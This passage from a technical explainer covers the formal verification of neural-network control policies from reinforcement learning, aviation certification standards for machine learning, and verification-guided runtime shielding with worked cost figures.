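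The user can often shrink the uncertified part further by splitting each of the ten regions into smaller boxes. If the regions are of equal size and the fast check certifies 14 of the 16 equal boxes in each, the uncertified volume falls from 1 per cent of the total to 0.125 per cent. The 160 extra checks take 16 seconds. The rest usually lies along the boundary between two actions, where the margin is close to zero. If the uncertified volume is still too large, retraining the policy for tighter bounds may help, but all 1,000 regions then need a new check.

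A user who switches to a weaker method to settle the open regions should always disclose it. A sampled result for ten regions is better than no information about them, but a certificate that combines it with 990 sound results is only as strong as the sampled part unless it reports the two separately.

### The cost of a false alarm and of a missed hazard

How much effort to spend on the open regions depends on how serious two kinds of error would be. If a safe region is treated as unsafe, the backup controller takes over unnecessarily and the system becomes slower or less useful. The other error is treating an unsafe region as safe, which leaves a hazard undetected.

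Let F be the cost of one unnecessary handover, M the cost of one unsafe action, and q the share of decisions in the region that are unsafe. Using the policy there costs qM per decision on average, and handing over costs F. Relying on the policy without a proof therefore makes sense only if

q < F/M.

For a warehouse robot that may bump into a padded barrier, F might be 1 euro and M 100 euros, so q has to be below 1 per cent. If 688 random states from the region all pass a test, the user can claim this with 99.9 per cent confidence. For a vehicle that could injure someone, M might be 10 million euros. The limit for q is then one in ten million, and the same confidence takes 69 million random tests in every region. At a million tests per second that is 69 seconds, longer than the exact check in the example. Sampling thus loses its speed advantage exactly where mistakes are expensive. (These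 tests also assume that the system visits the states of a region evenly, which a running policy rarely does.)

The calculation leaves out the risk of the handover itself. Emergency braking on a motorway, for example, can cause a rear-end collision. If the backup controller causes an accident in one of every million handovers, a policy that fails less often than that is safer, and a loose verifier that forces needless handovers makes the system more dangerous. In such a system, tightness affects safety as well as performance, and the backup controller needs verification too.

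### What certifying bodies ask for

Conventional aviation software standards are designed for software whose developers write requirements, derive a design from them and can trace every line of code back to a requirement. A learned network can't be traced this way because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies this as the gap that the machine learning standard they are jointly writing has to fill.

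The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on the same problem as a regulator and publishes its expectations in a concept paper, currently at Issue 02. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026. It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Among older documents, DO-330 covers the qualification of software tools, DO-333 covers formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for the robustness of neural networks.

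| Document | Status in October 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | published in March 2024 | not covered |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | proposal, comments closed in August 2026 | covered |
| NPA 2025-07 | proposal of November 2025 | to follow later |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 | left to a second issue |
| DO-330 and DO-333 | published in 2011 | not specific to machine learning |
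| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | published in 2023 | neural networks in general |

EASA states that Issue 02 is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but applicants can use it to prepare an approval, and EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later.

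The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard excludes reinforcement learning even more clearly. According to the committee's slides, the first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning and do not change after deployment. It also covers functions only up to development assurance level C, on a scale from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where failure has no effect on safety. The standard therefore cannot be used for a learned function that the hazard assessment puts at A or B.

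In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The ACAS Xu networks fit the standard's definition of supervised learning because engineers trained them to copy a table. A network with the same weights that had learned by trial and error would not fit, although a verifier would give the same results for both. Developers might be tempted to train a second network to imitate a policy learned by trial and error, then submit the second network for approval. It is unclear whether an authority would accept this, since the imitation would inherit any unsafe behaviour from the original policy.

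Formal methods have a place in these plans. EASA studied them with Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, in a project that ended in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summary, these methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. Collins Aerospace (2023) describes the outcome as a proposal to accept formal methods as a means of compliance for several key certification objectives.

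The evidence for that proposal comes from a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for ground maintenance, which is some way from a control policy. The study recommends no particular tool, and EASA lists scalability as a remaining challenge. EASA reports that one of the three test cases in a follow-up research project was ACAS Xu for drones, which is closer to control. The SAE and EUROCAE draft also covers formal methods, and in March 2025 EUROCAE (2025) released a video in which two committee members discuss their use.

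### Soundness, tightness and probabilistic evidence

DO-333 is the closest thing to a rule about verifiers. It accepts an analysis as formal only if the analysis is sound, but it does not require completeness, so an approximate verifier that often returns "unknown" can qualify in principle. A proof under DO-333 can replace some tests but not all of them, as Collins Aerospace (2019) also told its engineers. The remaining tests matter for neural networks because the deployed arithmetic may differ from the verifier's.

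Neither the committee's slides nor EASA's published account of its framework sets a figure for tightness. ISO/IEC 24029-2 likewise describes how to select and apply formal methods but leaves the thresholds to the user. A regulator has good reason not to set a figure, because a sound but loose verifier harms only the applicant, who fails to prove a safe policy safe. Tightness matters indirectly, because it affects how much of the operating range the applicant can certify.

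The position on probabilistic guarantees is less clear. Under DO-333, a method that may accept an unsafe region because the sampled states happened to be safe is not a formal analysis. It could still count as testing or supporting evidence, and the study with Collins Aerospace combined formal methods with statistical techniques. The draft standard may be more permissive, since SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That wording allows for a measured error rate, but it does not establish that a 0.5 per cent share of unsafe states with 99.9 per cent confidence would be acceptable for any function. An applicant should agree on such figures with the authority before relying on them.

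The verifier may also need approval. DO-330 and the software standard DO-178C require a tool to be qualified when it replaces a manual step and nobody checks its output. Because a verifier can miss an error in the policy but cannot introduce one, the rules for it are less strict than for tools that can introduce errors. At assurance level C, the verifier falls into the lowest of five qualification levels, so the applicant mainly has to define what it must do in its intended use and show that it does so. At levels A and B, the verifier must be qualified one level higher if the applicant also uses the proof to drop other verification work.

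In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools. Such a tool may not need qualification if somebody verifies its output fully and independently. If authorities treat neural network verifiers the same way, a verifier would have a practical advantage if a small separate program could check its proofs, because the applicant could concentrate on qualifying that program.

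Even a qualified verifier provides only part of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. AMLAS, an established method for building such arguments, was designed for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it into an iterative process for reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. No verifier connects the verified property to the hazard it is meant to prevent, but an applicant could use a safety case to do so.

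### Shielding only the regions that lack a proof

A proof for the whole operating range is often impossible because the policy is unsafe somewhere in that range. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks and analysed the five best. In the simpler task, Particle World, these five reached their targets in about 95 per cent of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. A verifier still found unsafe states for all five, and none of the hundreds of policies was safe over the whole input domain.

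The usual remedy is a shield, a separate program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that would break a rule. If there is an obstacle on the left and the policy chooses to turn left, the shield might substitute a right turn. Engineers can generate a shield automatically from rules written in a formal logic, and the shield then guarantees that the combined system obeys those rules.

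A full shield checks every decision. In Particle World, it removed all collisions but made each run take 31 to 40 times as long to compute. Most of this checking was unnecessary, because the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

Corsi and colleagues therefore use verification to find out where the shield can stay off. Their method has five steps:

1. The sampling method ε-ProVe splits the input domain into boxes that look safe and boxes that contain unsafe states.
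2. Marabou, an exact verifier, checks every box that looks safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box moves to the unsafe group.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones.
4. A solver rewrites the list of unsafe boxes as a shorter logical formula.
5. In operation, the shield is active only when the current state lies in one of the unsafe boxes.

Every possible error in this chain leads to more shielding. If sampling misses an unsafe corner, Marabou finds it. If clustering puts some safe states in the unsafe group, the shield checks some actions unnecessarily. For the same reason, a box must go to the unsafe group if the exact verifier runs out of time on it.

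The exact check took most of the preparation time. For the five Particle World policies, sampling took 4 to 8 minutes and the exact verifier, Marabou, took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. Clustering took at most about 4 minutes, and generating the shield took less than 3 seconds. These steps run only once, before release. The method sends every apparently safe box to the exact verifier, so checking the boxes with fast sound bounds first might reduce the total time. These bounds could settle many of the boxes in a fraction of a second, although Corsi and colleagues did not test this.

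The table compares the two kinds of shield in operation. The times were measured on a laptop and are multiples of the computing time without a shield. Each range covers five policies.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Full shield, computing time | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Guided shield, computing time | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Decisions with the guided shield active | 29 to 45% | 1 to 62% |
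| Time saved by guidance | 41 to 65% | 21 to 71% |

The largest time savings come with a weaker guarantee. In Mapless Navigation, where a robot finds its way using only local sensors, Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact check, so the shield stays off in regions that were classified as safe by sampling alone.

The Particle World figures also show how loose maps can activate a shield unnecessarily. The guided shield was active for 35 per cent of decisions on average, while the full shield changed only about 8.5 per cent of the actions. If the two sets of runs are comparable, roughly three quarters of the activations were unnecessary. Some of these come from boxes that are treated as entirely unsafe because one corner is unsafe, and others come from merging boxes.

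Merging the unsafe boxes is still worthwhile, because looking up the current state takes time too. Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe boxes per policy before clustering. With four inputs, checking one state against all of them would take up to 480,000 comparisons, about a hundred times the number of multiplications in the Cartpole network. The lookup seems to add noticeable computing time even after clustering. Three of the Mapless Navigation policies needed the shield for only 1 to 3 per cent of decisions. That should add at most about a tenth to the computing time, but the computing time rose by 50 to 80 per cent. The fourth step was meant to speed up the lookup but made it slightly slower, so the measurements exclude it.

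A shield also requires a model of how the environment responds and safety rules expressed in logic. Its replacement action obeys those rules but may be a poor one for the task. If no environment model exists, the system can use a simpler fallback: slow down, hand over to a person, or stay out of the uncertified regions.

Any fallback has to act while a safe action still exists. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the uncertified region begins 30 metres from an obstacle, a backup controller that takes over there cannot prevent the collision. The handover has to happen at least 10 metres earlier, inside the region where the policy's individual decisions are certified. A closed-loop check of the backup controller, started from the states in which it would take over, can show whether the handover happens early enough.
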